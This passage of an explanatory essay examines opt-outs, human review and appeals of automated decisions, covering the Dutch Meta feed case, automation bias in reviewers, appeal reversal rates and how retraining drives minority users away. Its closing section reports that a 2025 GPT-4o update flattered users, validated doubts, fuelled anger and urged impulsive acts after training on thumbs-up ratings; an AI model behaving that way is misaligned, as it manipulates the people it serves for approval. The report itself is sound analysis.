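In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram offered this choice. The alternative feed was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section. Someone who opened Instagram eight times a day would have had to switch feeds about 2,900 times a year to avoid profiling.

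On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve its Dutch users' choices and to make the switch directly accessible in several sections of the apps. The court reasoned that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). Meta had argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although roughly 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

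Meta withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, but it still disputes the breach and plans to argue the point in separate proceedings. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, the penalty would stop growing after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million, which the court thought excessive in the current situation.

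The appeal court accepted that, on some screens, Meta could put the feed without profiling behind a small downward arrow next to the words "For You", because it thought most people would recognise this as a menu. It didn't rule on a more serious complaint, that this feed had a stripped-down interface, because Bits of Freedom hadn't attached a legal claim to it. An alternative that works worse than the automated version discourages people from opting out just as much as one that is hard to find.

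In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now appears to comply with all the orders. The two sides still disagree about whether Meta complied on time, and Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Bits of Freedom found compliance hard to check because Meta introduced the changes in phases and often shows different users different versions of a screen. When a tester couldn't see the switch, the cause might have been an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. A court could make compliance easier to check by ordering the company to record which version each user saw.

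It is less clear how many people want the alternative. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling. Figures from before the Dutch changes could mislead. If an app resets a user's choice every evening and she changes it back every morning, a simple count of switches might make it look as if she keeps changing her mind. The records need to distinguish users' changes from the app's.

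People also give up at each extra step. Suppose 1,000 people want to refuse an automated decision and 20% of those remaining give up at every screen. After two screens, 640 are left, and after six, only 262. If accepting takes one click, refusing should also take one. A deployer can find the worst screen by comparing how many people open each one with how many get past it. These counts leave out people who never found the first screen, so the deployer also has to watch some people try to refuse.

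### The cost of waiting for a human

People may accept the software just because it is quicker. In the Philippines, applicants could talk to the AI at any time, even straight after receiving the invitation, and Jabarian and Henkel think this convenience may be a main reason why 78% chose it. An early interview might not lead to an equally early decision, however, because recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. To compare the two routes, a deployer should measure the time from application to decision, both on average and for the slowest tenth of cases.

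A delay can amount to a rejection when places are limited. Suppose an employer fills its 100 vacancies by the eighth day, the AI route takes two days and the human route takes twelve. Nobody who opted out gets a job, but the employer's records may list their applications as still open rather than rejected.

Equal waiting times would solve this. The employer could hold back every automated result for ten days, but if 9,000 applicants use the software and 1,000 opt out, that imposes 90,000 days of waiting to protect 1,000 people. Faster human decisions would be better. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 333 hours of staff time, and the employer would also need spare staff for busy weeks. Employers and universities filling a fixed number of places could use a common decision date. A lender has no fixed number of places to fill, so it could keep giving instant automated answers and set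 its loan officers a deadline of, say, three working days.

### How an opt-out can unravel

People may be afraid to refuse even when a deployer gives them clear notice, a simple form and a quick human decision. The legal scholar Scott Peppet explained why in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). When people can prove good things about themselves, those with the best records do so to get better terms, as when careful drivers let an insurer monitor them in return for a discount. The firm then thinks worse of everyone who hasn't shared their record, which gives the next-best group a reason to share theirs.

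Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. They all know their own scores and are considering opting out. The lender knows nothing else about people who opt out, so it treats them as average, at 50. The 5,000 people above 50 do better by accepting a score. The average of the rest is 25, so everyone above 25 accepts a score too, and the average falls to 12.5. After six rounds, only about 156 people still opt out, all with scores below 1.6. The opt-out is still available, but the lender now treats anyone who uses it as one of the worst risks.

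The process stops earlier if some people opt out whatever their score, perhaps on principle. Call their share of all applicants *q*. Everyone else opts out only if their score is below the average of the people who opt out, which we can call *t*. The group then contains the *q* objectors, who average 50, and a share (1 − *q*) × *t*/100 of low scorers, who average *t*/2. Setting the average of the whole group equal to *t* gives

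*t* = 100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

and the total share of applicants who opt out is √*q*.

| Share who opt out whatever their score | Score at which the lender treats people who opt out | Total share who opt out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% |
| 4% | 16.7 | 20% |
| 25% | 33.3 | 50% |

Principled objectors get worse terms because they are grouped with lower-scoring people who also opt out. In the third row, 400 of these objectors, with an average score of 50, get the terms of someone with a score of about 17.

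Real applicants often don't know their scores, which slows the process down. More importantly, a lender with a proper human alternative has other information about people who opt out, because a loan officer has looked at their finances. The more thorough the officer's assessment, the less each applicant is judged by the average of the people who opt out. Take an applicant who deserves a 70, in a group that averages 25. If the officer's findings count for 80% of the result and the group average for 20%, she is treated as a 61. If the officer only glances at the form and the weights are reversed, she is treated as a 34.

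Philippine job applicants who chose a human interviewer later did better in the firm's tests, scoring 3.37 against 3.14 out of 6 for language and 49.8 against 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skills. An employer that noticed this might think less of people who chose the AI than of those who opted out. The differences are small, and most of the sorting effects became statistically insignificant when Jabarian and Henkel compared people who had chosen an interviewer with people assigned the same kind of interviewer and controlled for other factors.

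Jabarian and the economist Pëllum Reshidi used the experiment to model what happens when employers treat applicants' choice of interviewer as information about them. According to Chicago Booth's summary, *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, employers that ignore the choice hire more people, including more poor matches, so workers gain and employers lose. If employers use the choice and applicants don't realise it, employers and strong applicants gain at the expense of weaker ones. Once everyone understands what the choice signals, employers and strong applicants still gain slightly, and weaker applicants remain worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. The opt-out doesn't collapse in this model as it does in the lending example, but it harms the people with the fewest other options.

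### Protecting people who refuse

The most direct remedy is to ban adverse inference, so that a deployer may not treat people worse for choosing either route. The ban can be expensive if the people who opt out really are riskier. Suppose a lender makes 500 loans to people who opted out, and 8% of them default instead of the expected 5%, which is 15 extra defaults. If each costs €3,000, the lender loses €45,000, or €5 for each of its 9,000 borrowers. Its loan officers could still avoid some of these losses by refusing anyone whose own finances looked weak.

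A lender can test whether its officers obey the ban by giving them matched files, half marked as opt-outs. If they approve 60 of 100 unmarked files and 48 of 100 marked ones, the mark is probably affecting their decisions. Comparing real approval rates is less reliable, because people who opt out may differ from other applicants in ways that justify different results.

It is better still if the person deciding can't tell who opted out. In one experiment, remote recruiters in the Philippines couldn't see whether an applicant had chosen an interviewer or been assigned one. The experiment assigned 10,079 remote applications to a human and another 1,774 applicants chose one, so only about 15% of the human group was there by choice. In an ordinary opt-out, everyone on the human route has asked for it, so hiding the form achieves nothing unless the deployer also sends other people there at random.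 Those people would have the same limited effect as the objectors in the table. Assigning 4% of applicants at random would stop the unravelling only at a score of about 17, and officers would then have to decide a fifth of all cases.

A ban also has to cover discounts. A lender that charges everyone €100 and refunds it to people who accept the software is making the others pay €100 to refuse. Human assessment does cost more, but the cost can be small when spread across all applicants. If 500 of 10,000 applicants opt out and each assessment costs an extra €15, the total is €7,500, or 75 cents per applicant. The deployer that receives a refusal should also keep it confidential. If the refusal went into a credit file, the next lender could draw the forbidden inference without having offered an opt-out.

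## Running human review after the decision

Most people learn that software was used to decide against them only when the refusal arrives, which is too late to opt out. They can still ask for human review if the law or the deployer offers it. Whether the review helps depends largely on what the reviewer reads first, how long she has, and whether her manager minds if she disagrees with the software, and the law usually leaves these details open.

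### Reviewing Marta's refusal

Marta, the nurse whose score of 585 fell below her lender's cut-off of 600, needs specific reasons in her refusal letter. If it says "The agency has only 14 months of records on you, which lowered your score by 40 points", she knows to send bank statements from her years abroad. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, asks deployers, when announcing a decision, to tell people which factors contributed to it, whether another organisation's data influenced it, and how to challenge it.

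The letter should also explain why the lender relied on the score. In a comment on Colorado's rules, published by Contestability, Thornhill separates the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. Marta may accept that her score of 585 is correct but still argue that it reveals little about someone who has been abroad for six years. If the lender's form only lets her correct data errors, she has nowhere to make that argument.

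Asking for a review should take one step. The ICO expects people will often put their case, ask for human intervention and contest the decision all at once, so one form can cover all three. The decision letter has to mention the right to a review prominently. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* describes a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention.

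The loan officer should then read Marta's application and payslips and write down a provisional decision before looking at the score. Even without the score, the officer will know that Marta was refused if the review queue contains only refused applications. The lender can get closer to an independent reading by mixing some approved applications into the queue and passing on Marta's new documents without her letter of complaint, which the officer reads before making a final decision. If one file in five is an approved application, 5,000 requests become 6,250 files, so officers have 25% more files to review.

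The officer also needs the authority to grant the loan herself. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) says the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system. A formal promise may not be enough. If the officer approves Marta's loan and Marta defaults, the lender's accounts show the loss with the officer's name beside it, but nobody finds out if the officer wrongly upholds the refusal. A lender that judges reviewers only by defaults therefore encourages them to refuse loans.

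Under the ICO draft, a deployer must respond within a month, or within three months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. A month is too long for many car buyers, and a lender that refuses people in seconds could reasonably aim to respond within a week. Someone who loses income while waiting, such as a person disputing a benefit decision, also needs the decision suspended until the review is finished.

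Finally, the officer records what she looked at, what she first decided, what changed her mind and why. If the log shows that she spent 40 seconds on the file and never opened the employment contract, the lender knows that Marta hasn't had a review.

### What British and Dutch authorities expect of a reviewer

The ICO distinguishes meaningful human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which comes after a solely automated decision when the person affected asks for it. The reviewer needs much the same training, discretion and authority in both cases. For an intervention, the ICO says the reviewer should also have access to all the relevant data and original facts the system used, and consider any new evidence the person sends. Spot checks don't count as human intervention either, because the person affected can't start one.

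These standards are still a draft. In *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026), the law firm Hogan Lovells expected a final version in the summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice based on it. The safeguards are already law, so a deployer can't wait for the final text before training its reviewers.

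In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick advises a government department on science but was writing in a personal capacity.

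*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also wants a law requiring organisations to disclose their use of AI in significant decisions and explain it in a way people can understand. The committee also found that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot the risks. This affects human review, because a loan officer can hardly judge the limits of a bought-in model if the vendor never told the lender what they were. None of this is binding yet. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government missed its two-month deadline to respond and made no commitments.

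The Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidance on the same subject in July 2025. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on court rulings, research and its staff's experience. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* lists four chapters, on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. In the final version, assessors must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An officer who only rereads the fields behind Marta's score would not meet this requirement.

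Employers may believe they meet such standards when they don't. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator engaged with thought their recruitment software only supported decisions. Hiring managers had instructions to review every score, but the ICO often saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager studies the candidates marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so the software decides the outcome for the red candidates even though a human decides for others in the same recruitment round.

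The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The managers in the ICO's case study might well have said the same, which is a reason to distrust surveys of human oversight.

### Why reviewers side with the machine

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow automated output without checking it enough. People either miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation despite having better evidence in front of them.

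*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, most students followed it, even though other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

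Wrong AI suggestions also mislead professionals, even experienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a classification that supposedly came from an AI system. The classification was deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. The most experienced radiologists were right on 82% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but on only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

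In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Doctors who were given some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%, while those given advice without these errors scored about 85%. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, so the training that regulators recommend doesn't seem to be enough on its own. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group. When the bias was severe, participants followed it in up to 90% of cases.

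Most of these people saw the machine's answer before giving their own, and none of them heard from the person concerned. A loan officer reviewing Marta's case could avoid the first problem by reading the file before seeing the score, and Marta's evidence would deal with the second.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they ask people to do something that, on the evidence, they can't do reliably. The rules then make a flawed system look acceptable, because the agency can point to the official who checks the algorithm instead of defending the algorithm itself. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame instead of the people who bought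 the software.

Some of his evidence comes from experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), members of the public predicted whether defendants would fail to return to court or borrowers would fail to repay. An algorithm's advice made their predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's own. Participants couldn't tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been, which is what a reviewer has to judge.

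In a second experiment, with 2,140 participants, Green and Chen (2021) found that showing people a risk score also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the lending task, participants became more cautious, so they granted about 8% less aid. A reviewer who sees a score could therefore estimate more accurately whether Marta will repay and still become less willing to lend to her.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. Many existing review procedures would probably fail this test because nobody has measured whether they work.

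His argument is strongest against review by officials who must check a stream of recommendations using the same data as the software. It is weaker against a review that someone requests, because people usually request one when they have information that the software lacked. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two tended to improve the result. A reviewer with Marta's foreign bank statements could well outperform the software, but a reviewer with only her score almost certainly wouldn't.

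This reply does not resolve the worry about legitimacy. Robodebt claimants won at the tribunal for years while the agency went on averaging everyone else's income, and an agency can use a good appeal process as an excuse for keeping a bad system. Reviewers therefore need a way to report faults that affect many people, and those reports should go to somebody other than their manager.

### Evidence that better review can work

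The most encouraging evidence comes from officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of suspected child neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They had other information, including what the caller had told them. This fits the view that reviewers do best when they have their own information about the case.

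Changing the order of work can help too. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by having them answer first or wait for the advice. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. They also disliked the designs that worked best, so a deployer that chooses review software based on reviewers' preferences may end up with a less effective design.

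Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's findings makes them more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to do this, they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This trade-off is acceptable in a review, since Marta already has the software's opinion and wants another one, but the method would be a poor choice where the software is usually right and the reviewer has nothing to add.

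Accountability also reduces automation bias. In a follow-up to the cockpit study, Skitka and colleagues (2000) told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy, and those participants made fewer errors. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Johann Laux (2024) argues that institutions should plan for overseers who are incompetent or have bad incentives. Among other safeguards, he wants overseers to justify their decisions and share decision-making with others.

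Some courts already consider such arrangements. According to Shoosmiths, several controls counted against classifying decisions as solely automated in a recent Austrian case. These included training staff to assess independently, keeping records, and discussing results with the people concerned.

A deployer can test its reviewers by adding to their queue refusals that it knows are wrong. Airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of fictional weapons onto the X-ray screen. If reviewers correct 35 of 100 such refusals, they are probably missing about two-thirds of similar mistakes in real cases. Green asks for this kind of evidence, but few deployers could produce it today.

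### Why 80% of appeals can succeed when 10% of refusals are wrong

Some of the best data on appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance option in America's public health programme for older people. Insurers fully or partly denied about 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2024, according to the health research organisation KFF (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers reversed about 81% of the denials appealed. The figures cover denials by both staff and software.

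The 81% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show that 81% of all denials were wrong. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleged that an algorithm that predicts how long patients need care had a 90% error rate, because 90% of appealed denials had been reversed. The suit also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if both figures are right, they show errors in only about 0.18% of cases, and the error rate in the rest is unknown.

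People who appeal differ from those who don't. Many have a strong case, a missing document or a doctor who will write for them. Suppose software refuses 100,000 people, 5,000 ask for review, and perfect reviewers reverse 4,000 refusals. Very different systems could produce those figures:

| | If 10% of refusals are wrong | If 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | 10,000 | 50,000 |
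| Wrongly refused people who ask for review | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Correctly refused people who ask for review | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrongly refused people who never ask | 6,000 | 46,000 |

The appeals alone show only that between 4% and 99% of the refusals were wrong. To narrow this range, the deployer has to review a random sample that includes people who never complained. The inspector general of the US health department did this for Medicare Advantage in 2022, using 250 denials from one week in 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 81% of appealed denials that were reversed, although the years differ and insurers reverse some denials because a doctor has sent new information.

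A 13% error rate is still serious. If that rate applied to the 4.1 million denials in 2024, insurers would have wrongly denied about 530,000 requests. Appeals led to about 380,000 reversals, and some of those probably corrected incomplete paperwork rather than bad decisions.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Humans made some of the original decisions, and users never challenged most of the billions of decisions that platforms made.

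Users can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Very few users take a dispute this far, so the 52% isn't a measure of how often the platforms' own reviewers are wrong. One body, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. Many of these were default rulings, made because the platform hadn't supplied the content, so they don't show whether the post broke the platform's rules.

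A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers agree with everything. The ICO advises deployers to monitor reversals, because frequent ones may point to a fault in the system. In 2019 it also wanted their monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have really assessed its output.

### From two reviewers to 21

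Suppose a deployer refuses 100,000 people a year, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review takes 40 minutes. The reviews would take about 3,300 hours a year, which is about two full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours each, with no cover for holidays or busy months.

Writing a good objection used to take an evening and some confidence, but a chatbot can now produce one in a minute from a photograph of the refusal letter. If this raised the share of refused people who ask for a review to 50%, the reviews would take about 33,300 hours a year and require 21 reviewers. At €60,000 per reviewer, the annual cost would rise from about €125,000 to €1.25 million, or €12.50 for every refusal. If the deployer kept only two reviewers and tried to answer everyone, each case would get less than four minutes. People would still have a formal right to review, but the reviews would be as cursory as those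 the ICO found in recruitment.

There is some evidence that people are using AI in this way. In the United States, services such as Counterforce Health, Claimable and Fight Health Insurance write appeals against insurers' denials. In Britain, the Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a service that drafts objections to planning applications, and on fears that such tools would overwhelm planning departments. But the existence of these tools doesn't show how much they raise the number of appeals. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 11.7% of denials in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so there was no surge by then, though many of the tools were new or didn't yet exist. The 50% figure is a stress test, and a deployer should watch its monthly requests instead of assuming either outcome.

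More requests would also bring more mistakes to light. In the system where 10% of refusals are wrong, 4,000 of the 10,000 wrongly refused people ask for a review at 5% uptake. At 50%, perhaps 9,000 of them would, along with 41,000 people whom the software refused correctly. So 5,000 more people would get the right answer, many of whom could never have written the letter themselves. But the reversal rate would fall from 80% to 18%, and a manager might conclude that most complaints are now frivolous. Charging a fee or demanding handwritten forms would cut the workload by driving away many of those 5,000 people.

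Reducing the work in each case makes more sense, and AI can help. Software could collect the documents, translate them, and check that a payslip matches the employer's payroll record. Letting it summarise the case as well is risky, because an officer who reads "applicant provides no new evidence" sees the software's opinion before reading the file, and automation bias starts again. Using a different model for the summary gives only limited protection, because Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies tend to make the same errors. The software should therefore point to documents without recommending a result, and the log should record whether the officer opened them.

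A deployer can also let software reverse refusals but never uphold them. Suppose 30% of the 50,000 requests depend on one fact that software can verify at its source, such as current employment. Approving those requests immediately leaves 35,000 cases and reduces the staff needed from 21 to about 15. If help with documents also cuts the time per case from 40 minutes to 25, about nine are enough. A human still reviews requests that fail the automatic check, as British law requires for solely automated decisions. The Digital Services Act likewise forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

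Automatic approval is better suited to decisions that are easy to reverse. A wrongly restored social media account can usually be suspended again, but a lender may never recover a loan it granted on a forged payslip. Forgery is also getting easier, for the same reason that appeals are. The lender could approve automatically only when the facts come directly from an employer or bank, and have an officer recheck a random one in 20 of those approvals. For 15,000 approvals, the officer would recheck 750, which would take 500 hours, or about a third of one reviewer's year.

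## Using departures and opt-outs as feedback on the system

People who leave a system, opt out in advance or appeal its decisions give its designer information about its alignment. Alignment here means how well the system serves the people it is meant to serve, including those it makes decisions about. The designer could use that information to correct the system for everyone, including people who never complain. But an exit rate is easy to misread, because people leave only if they have the means to.

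### When the worse system loses nobody

In the simplest model, a person leaves when the harm a system does to her exceeds her switching cost. Take two invented systems that each decide about 100 people's cases. System A harms 40 of them by 100 units each, but their switching cost is 150 units, so nobody leaves. System B harms five people by 100 units each, and their switching cost is 20 units, so all five leave.

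The people under A bear a total harm of 4,000, while those under B bear 100, because the five people who leave each bear a harm of 20 in doing so. A regulator who ranked the systems by exit rate would still put A first, because its exit rate is 0% and B's is 5%.

In this model, the exit rate does give some information about losses, because nobody who stays is losing more than it would cost to leave. At B, the 95 people who stay are each losing at most 20. At A, we know only that nobody is losing more than 150, so people there could still be losing a lot. A designer who suspects lock-in could offer a random sample of people a cheaper exit. If A offered ten of its 100 people an exit costing 20, about four would take it.

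Departures are hard to interpret because harm isn't the only reason people leave. Fraudsters avoid a fraud detector that works, and people who opt out before a decision can only guess how the system would treat them.

People may also stay with a system that treats them unfairly. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes a simulated lending experiment in which the chance to improve their qualifications kept people, especially those in the disadvantaged group, engaged with a model that was unfair across groups. The study suggests that lenders with a fairness problem could use guidance on improving qualifications as a temporary way to retain users. That might well help the borrowers too, but it would hide the problem from anyone watching departures. The study acknowledges that perceived fairness might matter more if several lenders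 were competing.

### How retraining can drive a minority away

Departures can make a system worse if its developer retrains it on data from the people who remain. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, and a small group with an unusual accent has little effect on the average, so the model works badly for them. Some members of the group stop using it. The next version is trained on fewer of their voices, so it works even worse for those who stayed, and more of them leave.

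The retention equation in the paper describes how many users a group has in each round:

users next round = users now × *ν*(*R*) + *b*

Here *R* is the group's average loss (roughly, how badly the model serves it), *ν* gives the share of users who stay at that level of loss, and *b* is the number of newcomers. The developer then retrains the model on the current users.

A hypothetical example shows the effect. A speech recogniser has one setting, which ranges from 0, perfect for the majority accent, to 1, perfect for the minority accent. Each group's error rate is the square of the distance between the setting and the group's ideal setting. Training for the lowest average error puts the setting at the minority's share of users. Each month, 100 new people with each accent join, and each group loses a share of its members equal to its error rate.

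With 400 users in each group, both would have an error rate of 25%, and newcomers would exactly replace those who left. The run starts slightly off balance:

| | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority users | 440 | 562 | 927 |
| Minority users | 360 | 271 | 147 |
| Majority error rate | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| Minority error rate | 30% | 46% | 75% |
| Average error rate | 25% | 22% | 12% |
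| People leaving that month | 198 | 183 | 127 |

Overall, the company has more users, a lower average error rate and fewer departures, even though the recogniser has become almost useless to the minority. Even counting departures by group would not reveal this, because about 109 minority users leave in both the first month and the last. Only the minority's departure rate shows the change, rising from 30% in the first month to 75% in the last.

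Hashimoto and colleagues found the same kind of instability in a simulation that began with two groups of equal size and a model that was similarly accurate for both. Random fluctuations were enough to destabilize it, and in most runs the model's accuracy for the group that fell behind dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining.

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst-served people instead of the average person. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The method ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it. With a threshold of 0.2, a loss of 0.3 counts as 0.01 and a loss of 0.6 counts as 0.16, so the second counts 16 times as much. In the simulation, the method kept the worse-served group's accuracy at about 80%.

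They also tested the method on text autocomplete, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Online workers typed the tweets with different versions of the autocomplete and rated each version. For the African-American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%. It lowered both slightly for the Standard American English tweets. The later rounds were simulations based on the workers' answers, because retraining repeatedly with real users would have cost too much.

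Protecting the minority can leave a company with fewer users overall. In the hypothetical run, serving both accents equally would keep the error rate at 25% for everyone. After a year the company would have about 800 users instead of 1,074, so it has a commercial reason to let the minority leave.

Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the groups that have historically suffered discrimination. Their account is still a useful warning for lenders, who never learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid. A group can therefore disappear from a lender's data without anyone choosing to leave.

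### Later work on retention

Data from a commercial music service fit the warning. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions and counted users as lost after 30 days without one. Close to half of those who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Niche listeners may differ in other ways, so bad recommendations may not explain the whole gap. In the paper's model, the niche group disappears once the majority's share of users passes a threshold. That threshold can move, so a service that seems on course to keep both groups may start losing one.

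The people who stay also dominate the data. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a user's chance of leaving in each period as (1 − *q*) × (1 − *e*), where *q* is the quality of the recommendations and *e* is a trait that makes the user more likely to stay. If *q* is 0.5 and equal numbers of people arrive with *e* at 0.75 and at 0.25, the first group stays for eight periods on average and the second for fewer than three. The first group eventually makes up 75% of the audience, so a survey of current users would mostly reach people who tolerate bad recommendations.

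Competition can change the outcome. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models people who move towards whichever service works best for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. In the stable outcomes, each group settles with one service, and one of these outcomes is the best overall division of groups among services. So speakers with the minority accent might end up with a recogniser that suits them. But this requires a second provider willing to serve them. A benefits claimant has no such alternative, and a rejected borrower may not find one.

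A developer can also limit harm directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats training a system that affects many people as a problem of combining their conflicting preferences. It notes that pooling everyone's feedback can give minorities too little weight, and derives ways to maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. In the speech example, a 35% cap on either group's error rate would keep the setting at 0.41 or above, where the majority's error rate is 17%. The developer would still need to know what the people who left had wanted, which current users' feedback can't supply.

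### A monopolist without its critics

Hirschman saw that an organisation may be glad to lose people. He argued that a lazy monopolist can be better off with a little competition, because rivals take away its most demanding customers and leave it with those who demand less. He compared this with Latin American rulers who encouraged their political opponents to go into exile.

An opt-out can have the same effect. Imagine a benefits agency that receives 200 complaints a month about its software, half of them from 300 claimants who know the rules well. It offers those 300 a caseworker instead, and they accept. Complaints fall by half, although the software hasn't changed. The agency should treat each opt-out as a possible complaint, ask what prompted it, and check whether the same fault affects anyone still in the system.

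### When coming back becomes the goal

A company that competes for users is tempted to do the opposite and treat their return as proof that the product is good for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the company scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that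 it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company tested several versions of ChatGPT on small groups of users. According to four employees, people preferred the sycophantic version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Retention seems to have influenced which version the company released, although it wasn't the training target in this account.

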